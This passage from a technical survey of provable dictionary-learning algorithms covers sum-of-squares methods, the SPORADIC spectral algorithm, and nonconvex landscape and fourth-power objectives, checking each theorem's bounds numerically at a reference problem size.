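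| Column-wise error (ε) | k = 64 (δ = 2/3) | k = 1,024 (δ = 1/3) | k = 4,096 (δ = 1/6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 (0.5) | 9 | 13 | 20 |
| 0.32 (0.1) | 156 | 174 | 209 |
| 0.10 (0.01) | 14,000 | 14,200 | 14,600 |

Even the smallest entry corresponds to about 3 × 10³² steps. The theorem also requires a very small τ, because the proof bounds the error in P by τσ^d d^d. For σ = 4 and d = 30, τ would have to be below about 10⁻⁶², but τ is already 6 × 10⁻⁵ with only two active atoms per sample. The guarantee therefore does not apply at the reference size, and Barak and colleagues describe the algorithm as efficient only in the asymptotic sense.

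Arora and colleagues object that the guarantee is weak even asymptotically. They argue that most applications need an error of about 1/k, since a sample mixes k atoms and their errors can add up. With ε = 1/k, the exponent in the running time grows like a power of k, so the running time becomes exponential.

Barak and colleagues had already suggested in 2014 that a local method could start from their output when the dictionary satisfies stronger conditions. They added that a rough estimate of an atom is often enough to tell whether a feature is on or off in a given sample, and that no method could recover the atoms exactly without incoherence or exact sparsity.

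In 2015 this handover did not work for dense coefficients, because the update rule of Arora and colleagues needs k below about √n, where sum-of-squares has no advantage. Ruetz and Schnass later covered much denser coefficients, but they need a starting error of order 1/log m, which is smaller than the 2014 theorem can guarantee. Reaching it would require d of order log² n, so d^d would grow faster than any power of n and τ would have to be below 1/m.

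### Polynomial time at constant sparsity

The quasipolynomial time comes partly from step 3, which has to make one atom outweigh all the others combined. Ma, Shi and Steurer (2016), in *Polynomial-time tensor decompositions with sum-of-squares*, only tilt the pseudo-distribution slightly towards one atom. For orthonormal atoms, they draw a single Gaussian vector g and compute the top eigenvector of

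Ẽ[⟨g, u⟩uuᵀ].

If Ẽ is an actual uniform distribution over m orthonormal atoms, the atoms are eigenvectors of this matrix, with eigenvalues ⟨g, aᵢ⟩/m. The top eigenvector is an atom whenever one ⟨g, aᵢ⟩ is larger than each of the others, regardless of how large the others' sum is. This is a version of Jennrich's algorithm, a classical method for decomposing tensors, and it needs only moments of constant degree.

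But a small bias in the pseudo-distribution can ruin it. Suppose each atom aᵢ becomes aᵢ + 0.1w for a fixed unit vector w. The matrix then contains the term 0.001⟨g, w⟩wwᵀ, while each atom contributes a term of size ⟨g, aᵢ⟩/m. With m = 16,384, the unwanted term's coefficient is about 16 times larger, and the top eigenvector may be w. Ma and colleagues prevent this by requiring the largest eigenvalue of Ẽ[uuᵀ] to be at most about 1/m. The uniform distribution over the atoms satisfies this condition, but the biased one violates it, with an eigenvalue of about 0.01. The constraint acts like a high-entropy requirement because it forces the pseudo-distribution to spread out over all the solutions.

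Their extension of this method to overcomplete dictionaries runs in polynomial time even when τ is a constant. For a column-wise error of order √η, the algorithm takes n^(O(d)) samples and time, where d is of order (log ‖A‖)/η and ‖A‖ is the spectral norm. With the hidden constants set to 1 and ‖A‖ = 2, the exponent is about 7 for an error of 0.32 and about 69 for an error of 0.1. The required τ is still d^(−O(d)), which for d = 7 is about 10⁻⁶, again too small for two active atoms at the reference size.

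Incoherence helps much more with accuracy. Replace each atom a by a ⊗ a, the list of all n² products of two of its entries. This squares the inner products between atoms, so 1/64 becomes 1/4,096. In the larger space, the 16,384 atoms can be linearly independent and nearly orthonormal, although they cannot be in the original one. If all inner products are at most ρ in absolute value, Ma and colleagues need moments only of order

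(1 + log σ) · log(1/η)/log(1/ρ).

The dependence on accuracy is now logarithmic. For ρ = μ/√n, a constant order is enough even when η is a power of 1/n.

The remaining error comes from the distortion of the polynomial, which is of order τ when d and σ are constant. Ma and colleagues say only that separated atoms give better parameters for dictionary learning, but their bound suggests a column-wise error of order √τ. With τ = n^(−δ), this error is well below 1/log n, which is small enough for the local methods of Ruetz and Schnass. Initializing alternating minimization with sum-of-squares could then give a global guarantee for k near n^(1−δ) on incoherent dictionaries. In that case, Arora's objection would no longer apply, although the running time of the semidefinite program would remain a drawback.

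### Spectral algorithms taken from the proofs

Much of that computation goes into searching over all pseudo-distributions, even when the proof uses only one particular matrix. In *Fast spectral algorithms from sum-of-squares proofs*, Hopkins, Schramm and colleagues (2015) write such matrices down directly, shrink them, and compute an eigenvector.

Their simplest example is related to complete dictionaries. The task is to find one sparse vector in an n-dimensional subspace of N-dimensional space that is otherwise random, an idealized version of finding a row of X in the row space of Y. Let the columns of an N × n matrix be an orthonormal basis of the subspace, and let b₁, ..., b_N be its rows. The algorithm takes the top eigenvector of

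Σ (‖bᵢ‖² − n/N) bᵢbᵢᵀ

as the weights for combining the basis vectors. This works because rows bᵢ tend to be slightly longer at positions where the sparse vector is nonzero. Linear programming needs the nonzero fraction to be below order 1/√n, the same limit as for ER-SpUD. The spectral algorithm allows a small constant fraction, provided that n is below about √N, and runs in nearly linear time. It is not a theorem about dictionaries, though, because there all the rows of X are sparse, not just one.

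Hopkins and colleagues recover up to about n^(4/3) random atoms from the overcomplete tensor Σ aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ. They multiply the tensor by itself to imitate its sixth-order version, then compress the result so that the unwanted cross terms largely cancel. Finding each atom takes about n^3.26 time, and finding all of them at the reference size would take about 10¹⁶ operations, which is feasible. Ma and colleagues recover up to about n^(3/2) atoms in polynomial time, but they use semidefinite programs. Neither result applies directly to dictionary learning with random signs, because the third moment of the samples is then zero. The cancellation also depends on the atoms being random, whereas the error in a dictionary's fourth moment can follow any pattern of dependence between atoms. Hopkins and colleagues also cite sum-of-squares lower bounds for related tensor problems as a sign that spectral methods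 cannot do much better there.

Schramm and Steurer (2017), in *Fast and robust tensor decomposition with applications to dictionary learning*, handle this kind of error, but only for dictionaries that are not overcomplete. They arrange the fourth moment of the samples as an n² × n² matrix. For orthonormal atoms, the part they want is Σ (aᵢ⊗aᵢ)(aᵢ⊗aᵢ)ᵀ, whose nonzero eigenvalues are all 1. Each pair of atoms adds three error terms. The first two, (aᵢ⊗aⱼ)(aᵢ⊗aⱼ)ᵀ and (aᵢ⊗aⱼ)(aⱼ⊗aᵢ)ᵀ, each contribute a total over all pairs with spectral norm at most τ. The third, (aᵢ⊗aᵢ)(aⱼ⊗aⱼ)ᵀ, can add up to a norm of about τm, which is 41 for m = 4,096 and τ = 0.01.

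The algorithm subtracts a small constant from every eigenvalue and sets the negative ones to zero, which removes most of the first two kinds of error. It then rearranges the entries of the matrix so that the third kind takes the form of the first, and repeats the truncation. Finally, it limits the large singular values of two rectangular rearrangements and extracts atoms with random Gaussian weights, much as Ma and colleagues do. Each step imitates one constraint of the semidefinite program, but the algorithm applies them one at a time.

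For τ below a fixed constant, this recovers 99% of the atoms with squared cosine at least 1 − O(τ), using about m³ samples and time of about m³n⁴. The remaining 1% may be missing because errors can cancel a few atoms completely, so the theorem does not bound the column-wise error. With n = m = 4,096, the bounds are 7 × 10¹⁰ samples and 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Schramm and Steurer suspect that about m² samples are enough, which would reduce the time at this size to about 5 × 10²¹ operations. A linear change of coordinates extends the result to any linearly independent atoms, with requirements that grow as the atoms approach linear dependence. Their paper leaves open whether the technique can work for overcomplete dictionaries, and Novikov and White's spectral method for that case uses a different approach.

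## A spectral algorithm for nearly linear sparsity

Clustering fails once k exceeds √n, because a single inner product is no longer enough to tell whether two samples share an atom. Novikov and White's algorithm, SPORADIC, still uses inner products, but for each sample it averages over all the others to estimate the subspace that the sample's k atoms span. It then finds individual atoms by intersecting these subspaces.

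### From weak correlations to a subspace

Take one sample y₀ and suppose all nonzero coefficients are ±1. If another sample y has support S, the average of ⟨y₀, y⟩² over the signs of y's coefficients is

Σ ⟨y₀, aᵢ⟩², with i running over S.

An atom of y₀ contributes about 1 to this sum, and any other atom contributes about k/n. At the reference size, with a random dictionary and k = 256 (four times √n), two samples share four atoms on average, and the sum is typically about 20. If y contains one particular atom of y₀, the sum rises to about 21. A single squared inner product has a standard deviation of about 28, so this difference is too small to see in one pair of samples, but averaging over many pairs reveals it.

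The subspace step works as follows:

1. Compute the ordinary covariance C = (1/N) Σ yᵢyᵢᵀ.
2. For a chosen sample yⱼ, compute the correlation-weighted covariance Cⱼ = (1/N) Σ ⟨yⱼ, yᵢ⟩² yᵢyᵢᵀ over all other samples.
3. Subtract the multiple of C that fits Cⱼ best, which gives Rⱼ = Cⱼ − (⟨Cⱼ, C⟩/‖C‖_F²) C. Here ⟨Cⱼ, C⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries.
4. Take the span of the top k eigenvectors of Rⱼ as the estimated subspace of yⱼ.

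Cⱼ is the matrix M from Arora and colleagues' pair reweighting with u = v = yⱼ, so it keeps all k atoms of yⱼ instead of singling out one shared atom.

With unlimited data, and leaving out some smaller terms,

(m/k) Cⱼ ≈ Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ + (k/m) vvᵀ + w AAᵀ,

where the sum runs over the atoms of yⱼ, v = AAᵀyⱼ, and w is the average weight, about 20 in the example. The first term contains the subspace, and its nonzero eigenvalues are around 1. The last term is much larger. For a random dictionary with m = 4n, the eigenvalues of AAᵀ run from about 1 to 9, so w AAᵀ ranges from 20 to 180 depending on the direction. But the ordinary covariance is (k/m)AAᵀ, so step 3 removes almost all of it.

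The middle term is also large, but it does little harm as long as v is nearly parallel to yⱼ, which already lies in the subspace. The deviation is of order √(n/m), so this part of the error shrinks as the number of atoms grows. More random atoms cover the directions more evenly, which brings AAᵀ closer to a multiple of the identity.

Novikov and White (2022), in *Spectral Subspace Dictionary Learning*, report that they first used only samples whose inner product with yⱼ passed a threshold. This worked in simulations, but they could not analyze it. Weighting every sample by the squared inner product instead made the proof manageable and improved accuracy.

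### Isolating one atom

The eigenvectors are perpendicular to each other, so they are a basis for the subspace and not the atoms themselves. If two samples share exactly one atom, though, their subspaces meet in the line through that atom. For denser samples the algorithm has to intersect more subspaces, because ℓ + 1 random supports share k^(ℓ+1)/m^ℓ atoms on average. At the reference size, this gives:

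| Active atoms (k) | Shared by 2 supports | Shared by 3 supports | Shared by 4 supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.000004 |
| 256 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 4 | 0.25 |

The algorithm uses the smallest group for which this average is at most one half: two subspaces for k = 64, three for k = 256 and four for k = 1,024.

Estimated subspaces never intersect exactly, so the algorithm looks for directions that nearly coincide. If the columns of Fᵢ and Fⱼ are orthonormal bases of two subspaces, the singular values of (I − FⱼFⱼᵀ)Fᵢ measure how far directions in the first subspace lie from the second. A shared atom gives a value near 0. The algorithm keeps the directions with values below 1/2, intersects them with the next subspace, and accepts the final result if exactly one direction remains. For two random subspaces with no direction in common, all the values stay above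 roughly 1 − 2k/n, which exceeds the 1/2 threshold when k is below n/4.

In most groups, the subspaces have no atom in common. With k = 256, a group of three isolates a given atom with probability about 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, so finding all 16,384 atoms takes about 2.7 million separate groups, or 8.1 million subspaces. The formula in Novikov and White's later proof gives only 3.8 million subspaces for a failure probability of 1/m, which would miss about 1% of the atoms. The proof assumes that (k/m)^ℓ, where ℓ is now the group size, is at least 1/(2m), but Novikov and White choose ℓ to make it smaller. Correcting this multiplies the count by at most m/k, so the running time is still polynomial.

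The proof uses each subspace in only one group to keep the trials independent, but an implementation could reuse them. With about 1,300 subspaces, each atom would lie in about 20 of them, which gives over a thousand triples per atom.

### Exact supports from rough atoms

The first version of the method stopped here, and its error shrinks only as n grows. SPORADIC adds two steps that use the rough atoms to find the exact support of every sample.

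To decide whether a sample contains an atom, the algorithm projects the estimated atom onto the sample's estimated subspace and checks whether the projection is longer than 1/2. The true length is 1 if the atom is in the support and about √(k/n) otherwise, which is 1/4 for k = 256 and n = 4096. This gap is wide enough that, for large enough n, the test recovers every support exactly even with errors of up to 1/8 in both the atoms and the subspaces.

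The algorithm then collects the samples that contain a given atom, averages yyᵀ over them, and subtracts the best multiple of C as before. The top eigenvector of the result is a better estimate of the atom. Once the estimate's error is below 3/(8√k), or 0.023 for k = 256, the sign of its inner product with a sample is guaranteed to match the sign of the atom's coefficient in that sample. The last step flips the samples with negative signs and averages all the collected samples, so that the other atoms cancel.

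The final error is about √(m/N), with an extra factor of √(log n) in the guarantee. Each atom appears in about Nk/m samples, and the other atoms in each sample add noise of length √k. The error does not depend on k because the extra noise from a larger k is offset by the larger number of samples containing each atom.

With exact supports, the error goes to zero as N grows while n stays fixed. If all nonzero coefficients are ±1, the supports and signs give the whole matrix X, and least squares could then recover A exactly. More data does not remove all of the error in the constant-error tensor methods. Novikov and White argue that those methods need superpolynomial time even for an error of order 1/log n. This overstates the time needed by Ma and colleagues' version for incoherent dictionaries, although that version still has an error floor.

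### The theorem

SPORADIC's guarantee is global, and it covers data without noise under these conditions:

- The dictionary satisfies RIP at sparsity 2k, with a constant of order √(k/n)·log n. Its atoms have inner products of at most order (log n)/√n.
- The covariance is nearly uniform, meaning that AAᵀ differs from (m/n) times the identity by at most order √(m/n).
- Each support is a uniformly random set of k atoms.
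- The nonzero coefficients are independent and symmetric around zero, with magnitudes between two positive constants.
- The number of atoms m is well above n log² n, and k is at most of order n/log^(6+η) n for some η > 0.
- The number of samples is at least of order max(k¹⁰/n⁶, m²k⁴/n³), up to logarithmic factors.

Random dictionaries meet the first two conditions with high probability. When m and k are both within logarithmic factors of n, the algorithm needs about n⁴ samples. With the same m and k = √n, it needs about n. Novikov and White suspect that a better way of subtracting the covariance would reduce n⁴ to about n³. Their current proof requires the total error across all entries of C to be small, which takes more samples than making the error small in any one direction.

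Uniform supports are a stronger assumption than the limits on dependence in the clustering theorems. The subtraction works because samples that contain an atom of yⱼ otherwise contain a random selection of atoms, whose contributions add up to a multiple of AAᵀ. If another atom often appears alongside one of yⱼ's atoms, it also gets extra weight and can enter the estimated subspace. Novikov and White leave open how far they could relax this assumption.

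### The bound at finite sizes

With constants set to 1 and η ignored, the theorem's sparsity limit of n/ln⁶ n is 0.012 at n = 4,096, which is less than one active atom. The limit reaches one atom when n is about 24 million. Although "almost linear", it stays below a √n limit until n is near 10²⁰.

The other conditions also fail at the reference size. The number of atoms would have to be well above 283,000. The bound on the subspace error includes a term of order mk log³ n/n², which is 0.56 for a single active atom and 144 for k = 256, but by definition the error is at most 1. The bound on the failure probability includes 2N² exp(−k²/m), which is above 1 unless k is well above √m. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing around k = √n at any size, even though the formula for N looks best there. This last problem probably comes from the proof, since the term comes from a bound on how many atoms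 two samples share, and small overlaps should make the task easier.

This does not show that the algorithm fails at n = 4,096. The theorem describes how the tolerable k grows once n is large enough, but does not specify how large n must be. If the unknown constant were 100,000 instead of 1, the limit at the reference size would be about 1,240 active atoms. The theorem does show that not every method based on inner products between samples is limited to about √n active atoms.

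For k = 256, the subspace error from limited data is about 4,096/√N, ignoring logarithmic factors. Reducing it to the 1/8 that the support test needs takes about 1.1 billion samples, and computing each subspace then takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations. The support test needs a subspace for every sample it classifies, so classifying 1.6 million samples, enough for a final error of about 0.1, would take about 3 × 10²² operations. That is a very large computation, but the smallest estimate for the original sum-of-squares algorithm was 3 × 10³² operations, for only 64 active atoms and a much larger error.

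### The experiments

In both experiments, Novikov and White tested the method on dictionaries with m = 2n, which is well below n log² n and far outside the range of their theorem.

The first experiment measured the largest k at which the recovered atoms had an average cosine above 0.95 with the true ones and fewer than 8% of the intersections gave a wrong answer. It used 30,000 samples at n = 500 and increased the number of samples N in proportion to n², n³ or n⁴. The largest tolerable k grew linearly with n when N grew like n⁴, and more slowly in the other two cases. This matches the theorem's growth rate with a far smaller constant, since n⁴ is 62.5 billion at n = 500. But the experiment estimated only 50 subspaces per dictionary and used supports chosen so that each consecutive pair shared a known atom, so it did not test the search for groups that isolate an atom or the recovery of a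 whole dictionary.

In the second experiment, Novikov and White compared the stages of SPORADIC, using n = 300 and 10,000 to 22,000 samples. With enough samples, sign-corrected averaging did as well as averaging with the true supports and signs, as the theory predicts. Unexpectedly, the eigenvector estimate from the previous step was slightly better than both at every sample size. Novikov and White do not know whether a larger N would reverse this order or whether the last step is unnecessary. They measured the error only on correctly recovered atoms, so the average errors do not give the column-wise error of the whole dictionary.

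### Imaging through changing media

Novikov has since worked on applying dictionary learning to imaging. *Imaging with super-resolution in changing random media* (Christie, Leibovich and colleagues, 2025) simulates an array of receivers that records waves from a few sources behind a region full of scatterers. Each atom is the signal the array would record from a source at one grid point. The atoms are unknown because the positions of the scatterers are unknown. With 361 grid points and three arrangements of scatterers, the dictionary has 1,083 atoms in 806 dimensions.

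Christie and colleagues cite SPORADIC's guarantee as a significant improvement on earlier ones. They describe it as exact recovery, but the theorem guarantees only arbitrarily small error. They run MOD instead of SPORADIC, with one decoding step per update, and combine five random starts, each with 50% more columns than needed. From 10,830 samples, this recovered the atoms accurately enough to locate the sources, even when the three arrangements were so similar that their atoms were highly correlated.

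SPORADIC has little to improve on in this problem because at most four sources are active at once, far below √806 ≈ 28. The problem also violates the theorem's assumptions, because sources from different arrangements never appear in the same sample, so the supports are not uniformly random.

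## Gradient methods on nonconvex objectives without bad local minima

MOD and similar methods often recover a dictionary from a random start, and the local convergence theorems do not explain why. One possible explanation is that every local minimum of the objective, a point lower than everything around it, is a correct answer. A method that only moves downhill stops at a local minimum, so the starting point would hardly matter.

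Convex functions have no bad local minima, but a useful objective for dictionary learning cannot be convex. It has to give A and −A the same value, and a convex function with minima at both would also have one halfway between them, at the zero matrix. A dictionary with m atoms has 2^m · m! equally good versions, one for each choice of signs and order, so the question is whether the objective has any other local minima.

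An experiment on photographs in *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere I* (Sun, Qu and Wright, 2015) suggested that the nonconvex objective might have no bad local minima. Sun, Qu and Wright cut each photograph into 4,096 patches of 8 × 8 pixels and fitted an orthogonal dictionary to them by alternating minimization. Over 100 random starts, the final sparsity scores for a photograph differed by less than 0.1%. Such close scores would be expected if all the local minima were equivalent, but they do not prove that the runs found the same dictionary.

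### The landscape for orthonormal atoms

Sun and colleagues look for one atom at a time, which reduces the number of equivalent answers from 2^m · m! to 2m. Suppose m = n and the atoms are orthonormal. If q is atom i, then qᵀY is row i of X. Since the rows of X are the sparsest vectors in the row space, the atoms should minimize the average of |qᵀy| over the columns y of Y, among all unit vectors q.

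ER-SpUD minimizes the same quantity under a linear constraint, where a solution spread over many atoms can have the lowest value because it is a short vector. This can't happen on the sphere, where all vectors have length one. In the earlier example with n = 4,096 and k = 128, rescaling the spread-out solution to length one raises its value from 0.012 to about 0.14, well above the single row's 0.031.

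Among all unit vectors q, the signed atoms minimize the average of |qᵀy|. Let z = Aᵀq be the list of inner products between q and the atoms, which also has length one. In the Bernoulli-Gaussian model, for a given support, qᵀy is Gaussian with variance v, the sum of zᵢ² over the support. The average of |qᵀy| is therefore proportional to the average of √v. Since v lies between 0 and 1, √v is at least v, and the average of v is θ. The average of √v is therefore at least θ, and it equals θ only at the signed atoms, because they are the only directions for which v is always 0 or 1. With θ = 0.1, the average of √v is 0.1 at an atom, 0.137 at the point halfway between two atoms, and about 0.316 for a direction spread evenly over thousands of atoms.

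This identifies the global minima for every θ below 1, but a descent method could still get stuck at another critical point, where the gradient is zero. Some critical points are saddles, from which the objective falls in some directions and rises in others. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Gradient Descent* (Gilboa, Buchanan and Wright, 2018) lists all the critical points for a simplified objective in which every sample has one active atom. They are the directions in which every nonzero zᵢ has the same magnitude. For n = 3, they point from the center of a cube to the centers of its 6 faces (minima), its 8 corners (maxima) and the midpoints of its 12 edges (saddles). The number of saddles grows exponentially with n, and for n = 10 there are 20 minima and 58,004 saddles.

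### Three regions and a trust-region method

For the actual data, Sun and colleagues replace |t| with the smooth function λ·ln cosh(t/λ), which rounds off the corner at zero over a width of about λ. They divide the sphere into 2n overlapping sections, one around each signed atom. Let r be the length of the part of q that is perpendicular to that atom. As r grows, the objective passes through three regions:

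- For r up to λ/(4√2), it is strongly convex, like the bottom of a bowl.
- From there to r = 1/(20√5), or about 0.022, it slopes steadily down toward the atom.
- Beyond that, it has negative curvature along the line through the atom, so some direction leads down even where the gradient is zero.

Each section therefore has exactly one local minimum, very close to its atom. The theorem requires λ to be below order n^(−5/4), which is about 0.00003 at n = 4,096 if the constant is 1, so the bowl is tiny. A random start almost always lies in the region of negative curvature.

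Gradient descent stops if it lands exactly on a saddle. The companion paper, *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere II* (2015), instead uses a trust-region method. At each step, this method builds a quadratic approximation of the objective from its first and second derivatives, minimizes the approximation within a small ball, and moves to the minimizer. At a saddle, the approximation curves downward in some direction, and the method moves in that direction. The method converges to a local minimum from any starting point. After finding one row of X, the algorithm removes one dimension from the row space and searches again.

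This gives a polynomial-time global guarantee for any complete dictionary and any θ below 1/3. At n = 4,096, the guarantee allows about 1,365 active atoms, compared with 64 for ER-SpUD. It was the first such guarantee with k proportional to n.

The large number of samples required is a serious drawback. For orthonormal atoms, the landscape theorem requires N to be of order n³/(λ²θ²), up to a logarithmic factor. With the largest allowed λ and a constant θ, this is about n^5.5, or 7 × 10¹⁹ samples at n = 4,096.

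Other complete dictionaries need more samples. Sun and colleagues first multiply the data by (YYᵀ/(Nθ))^(−1/2), which makes the atoms nearly orthonormal. The remaining error shrinks only like √(n/N), and the second derivatives of the objective magnify it by a factor of order n⁴. To keep the magnified error small, N must exceed order n · n⁸ = n⁹ (3 × 10³² samples) times the eighth power of the dictionary's condition number (the ratio of its largest to smallest singular value). Novikov and White quote a lower figure of n⁸. Sun and colleagues think the bounds could be improved, and that the smoothing function and this treatment of non-orthogonal atoms are likely reasons they are loose.

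### Gradient descent from a random start

The trust-region method needs second derivatives, which take a lot of computation in high dimensions. Plain gradient descent from a random start also works well in practice, and it almost never converges to a saddle. But it can pass so close to saddles that it takes a very long time to reach a minimum. Gilboa and colleagues point out that this happens for some objectives even when every saddle has a direction of negative curvature.

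They show that the direction of this curvature matters. In the simplified objective, for example, descent reaches the saddle halfway between atoms 1 and 2 only from points where z₁ and z₂ tie for the largest magnitude. These points form a ridge, and the objective curves downward on both sides of it. If the largest entry of z exceeds the second largest by a factor of 1 + ζ, descent increases ζ geometrically, so a tiny gap becomes large after a number of steps proportional to log(1/ζ), where ζ is the initial value.

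A random start has a lead of at least ζ₀ with probability at least 1 − 2ζ₀ ln n. For n = 4,096 and ζ₀ = 0.001, this is 98%. For the simplified objective, gradient descent with step size η then comes within r of an atom in every coordinate after order

(1/η)(√n/r² + log(1/ζ₀))

steps, where η can be of order 1/n. With r = 0.1 and all constants set to 1, this is about 26 million steps at n = 4,096. For the objective built from real samples, Gilboa and colleagues also prove convergence to the neighborhood of an atom at a rate that is a low-order polynomial in n, but only for orthogonal dictionaries.

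Bai, Jiang and Sun (2018), in *Subgradient Descent Learns Orthogonal Dictionaries*, use |qᵀy| without smoothing. This function has no gradient where qᵀy = 0, so they use a subgradient, which allows any slope between those on the two sides of the corner. Away from the corners, the subgradient is the average of sign(qᵀy)·y. They prove that subgradient descent from a random start recovers orthogonal dictionaries under mild statistical assumptions, without the heavy computation or careful initialization of earlier methods.

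### Maximizing fourth powers

A different way to favor sparse directions is to maximize the average of (qᵀy)⁴. In the Bernoulli-Gaussian model,

E(qᵀy)⁴ = 3θ(1 − θ) Σzᵢ⁴ + 3θ²(Σzᵢ²)².

For orthonormal atoms, Σzᵢ² = 1, so the second term is constant and the objective varies only with Σzᵢ⁴. This sum is largest when one entry of z is ±1 and the rest are zero, so the global maxima are the atoms and their negatives.

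Whether the atoms are peaks depends on the distribution of the coefficients. If the nonzero coefficients are ±1, the first factor becomes θ(1 − 3θ), which is negative for θ above 1/3, and the atoms become minima. Sun and colleagues saw a similar reversal in three-dimensional plots of their objective with uniformly distributed coefficients. The plots kept their usual shape when sparse coefficients depended on each other, but not when independent ones became too dense. They concluded that their method relies more on sparsity than on independence.

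Yuexiang Zhai and colleagues (2020) estimate the whole dictionary at once by maximizing the sum of the fourth powers of the entries of QᵀY over orthogonal matrices Q. With enough data, this amounts to maximizing the same sum for QᵀA. Each row of QᵀA has length one, so it contributes at most 1, and the total reaches n only if Q equals A up to order and sign. Novikov and White point out that Zhai and colleagues prove only that the global optimum is accurate, and do not guarantee that an algorithm reaches it in arbitrary dimension. The method of Zhai and colleagues also applies only to complete dictionaries.

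### Alternating minimization for complete dictionaries

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Simple Alternating Minimization Provably Solves Complete Dictionary Learning*, prove fast convergence for a method that does not search the sphere at all. For an orthogonal dictionary, each round has two steps:

1. Compute ÂᵀY and set every entry smaller than half the minimum coefficient size to zero. This gives X̂.
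2. Replace Â with the orthogonal matrix that best fits Y = ÂX̂, which a singular value decomposition of YX̂ᵀ provides directly.

The error at least halves in every round, and order n/θ² samples are enough, which is linear in n for a fixed θ. The theorem allows θ up to 1/144, or 28 active atoms at n = 4,096. At those values, it requires about 85 million samples if the constant is 1.

Despite the paper's title, the guarantee is local. The starting dictionary's total error, measured as the square root of the sum of the atoms' squared errors, must be at most of order 1/log n. At n = 4,096, 1/log n is about 0.12, or 0.002 per atom if the errors are equal. A random orthogonal dictionary has a total error of about 90. Liang and colleagues suspect that an error of order 1/log n in each atom would be enough.

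A global search on the sphere ends close enough to the atoms to provide such a starting point. But Sun and colleagues assume Gaussian coefficients, which can be arbitrarily close to zero, while Liang and colleagues require every nonzero coefficient to exceed a fixed size. The two theorems therefore cannot be combined into one guarantee.

For complete dictionaries that are not orthogonal, Liang and colleagues also transform the data first. The transformation requires order n² log n samples, and θ must be at most 1/5,600, which means less than one active atom per sample at n = 4,096, but they need no incoherence or RIP condition.

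### From two atoms to three

In an overcomplete dictionary, qᵀy includes small contributions from other active atoms even when q = a₁, but raising qᵀy to the fourth power makes them negligible. Qu, Zhai and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of the Optimization Landscapes for Overcomplete Representation Learning*, therefore look for the unit vector q that maximizes the average of (qᵀy)⁴. Barak and colleagues optimized the same degree-4 polynomial with semidefinite programs, whereas this paper maximizes it directly with local search.

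The formula for E(qᵀy)⁴ still holds, but Σzᵢ² can now vary with q. It is larger in directions where the atoms crowd together, which would bias the search toward those directions. Qu and colleagues prevent this by requiring a unit-norm tight frame, a set of unit vectors spread so evenly that AAᵀ = (m/n)I. Then Σzᵢ² = m/n for every unit vector q, so E(qᵀy)⁴ again depends on q only through Σzᵢ⁴.

Even then, the atoms need not be peaks. In the plane, let q be at angle φ. With two orthogonal atoms, at 0° and 90°,

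Σzᵢ⁴ = cos⁴φ + sin⁴φ = (3 + cos 4φ)/4.

This has four peaks of height 1, exactly at the signed atoms, and four valleys of height 1/2 between them. Now take three atoms, at 0°, 60° and 120°. Up to rotation and sign, this is the only unit-norm tight frame of three vectors in the plane. Since cos⁴φ = 3/8 + (cos 2φ)/2 + (cos 4φ)/8, and the cosine terms for the three atoms cancel,

Σzᵢ⁴ = 9/8

for every φ. The landscape is completely flat, and no amount of data would let this objective find the atoms. Sixth powers would work, because their sum is (30 + 3 cos 6φ)/32, which peaks exactly at the six signed atoms.

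A third dimension allows more atoms. The four directions from the center of a regular tetrahedron to its corners form a tight frame in three dimensions, and their landscape again has peaks only at the signed atoms. The landscape is flat again when the atoms lie along the six axes through opposite corners of a regular icosahedron.

| Dictionary | Largest inner product | Lowest Σzᵢ⁴ | Highest Σzᵢ⁴ |
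|---|---|---|---|
| 2 orthogonal atoms in the plane | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 evenly spaced atoms in the plane | 0.5 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 4 tetrahedron directions in space | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.04 |
| 6 icosahedron axes in space | 0.45 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

### What the overcomplete theorem covers

Qu and colleagues prove that such failures do not occur if the dictionary is incoherent enough and m/n is below about 3. They assume Bernoulli-Gaussian coefficients with θ between 1/m and 1/3. Let ρ be the largest inner product between two atoms, in absolute value. At a critical point, the weighted sum Σzⱼ³aⱼ is parallel to q. Taking its inner product with atom i gives

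zᵢ³ − αzᵢ + βᵢ = 0,

where α = Σzⱼ⁴ and βᵢ is the sum of zⱼ³⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ over the other atoms.

For orthonormal atoms, βᵢ is zero, so every zᵢ is 0 or ±√α, as in the cube picture. In an overcomplete dictionary, βᵢ can be as large as ρΣ|zⱼ|³. If this bound is much smaller than α^(3/2), each zᵢ is still close to 0 or ±√α. A critical point with one large entry is then near an atom, and a critical point with several is a saddle. If βᵢ is larger, this argument does not determine where the critical points are.

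The theorem therefore splits the sphere in two. The first region contains the points where

Σzᵢ⁴ ≥ 4ξρ^(2/3)(Σ|zᵢ|³)^(2/3)

for a constant ξ above 64. This is the requirement that βᵢ be small, raised to the power 2/3. Here every critical point is either a saddle that a search can escape or has a cosine of at least 1 − 5ξ^(−3/2), about 0.99, with an atom. This part of the theorem allows m/n up to ξ^(3/2)/8, which is 64 when ξ is near its minimum.

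In the rest of the sphere, Qu and colleagues show that there is always a direction of upward curvature, so there can be no peak. The limit of 3 comes from this region, and a short calculation shows why. Moving from q along a perpendicular unit vector v, the second derivative of Σzᵢ⁴ is four times

3 Σzᵢ²⟨aᵢ, v⟩² − Σzᵢ⁴.

Suppose a₁ is the atom closest to q, and we move from q toward it. If q is still far from every atom, the first term is at least about 3z₁². The second term is at most z₁²Σzᵢ² = z₁²m/n, so the first minus the second is positive whenever m/n < 3.

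This bound is very loose at typical points. At a random q in the reference size, z₁ is about 0.07, so 3z₁² is about 0.015, while Σzᵢ⁴ is about 0.003. The curvature is clearly upward there, even though m/n = 4. But the argument cannot prove this, because its bound on Σzᵢ⁴ is 0.02, which is larger than 3z₁².

With the stated constants, the theorem covers even fewer dictionaries. The full condition is

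m/n ≤ 3/(1 + 6ρ + 6ξ^(3/5)ρ^(2/5)),

and for any overcomplete dictionary this requires ρ to be below about 0.000125. By the Welch bound, even 4,097 atoms in 4,096 dimensions have a ρ of at least 0.00024. A dictionary with twice as many atoms as dimensions could qualify only if n were at least 33 billion.

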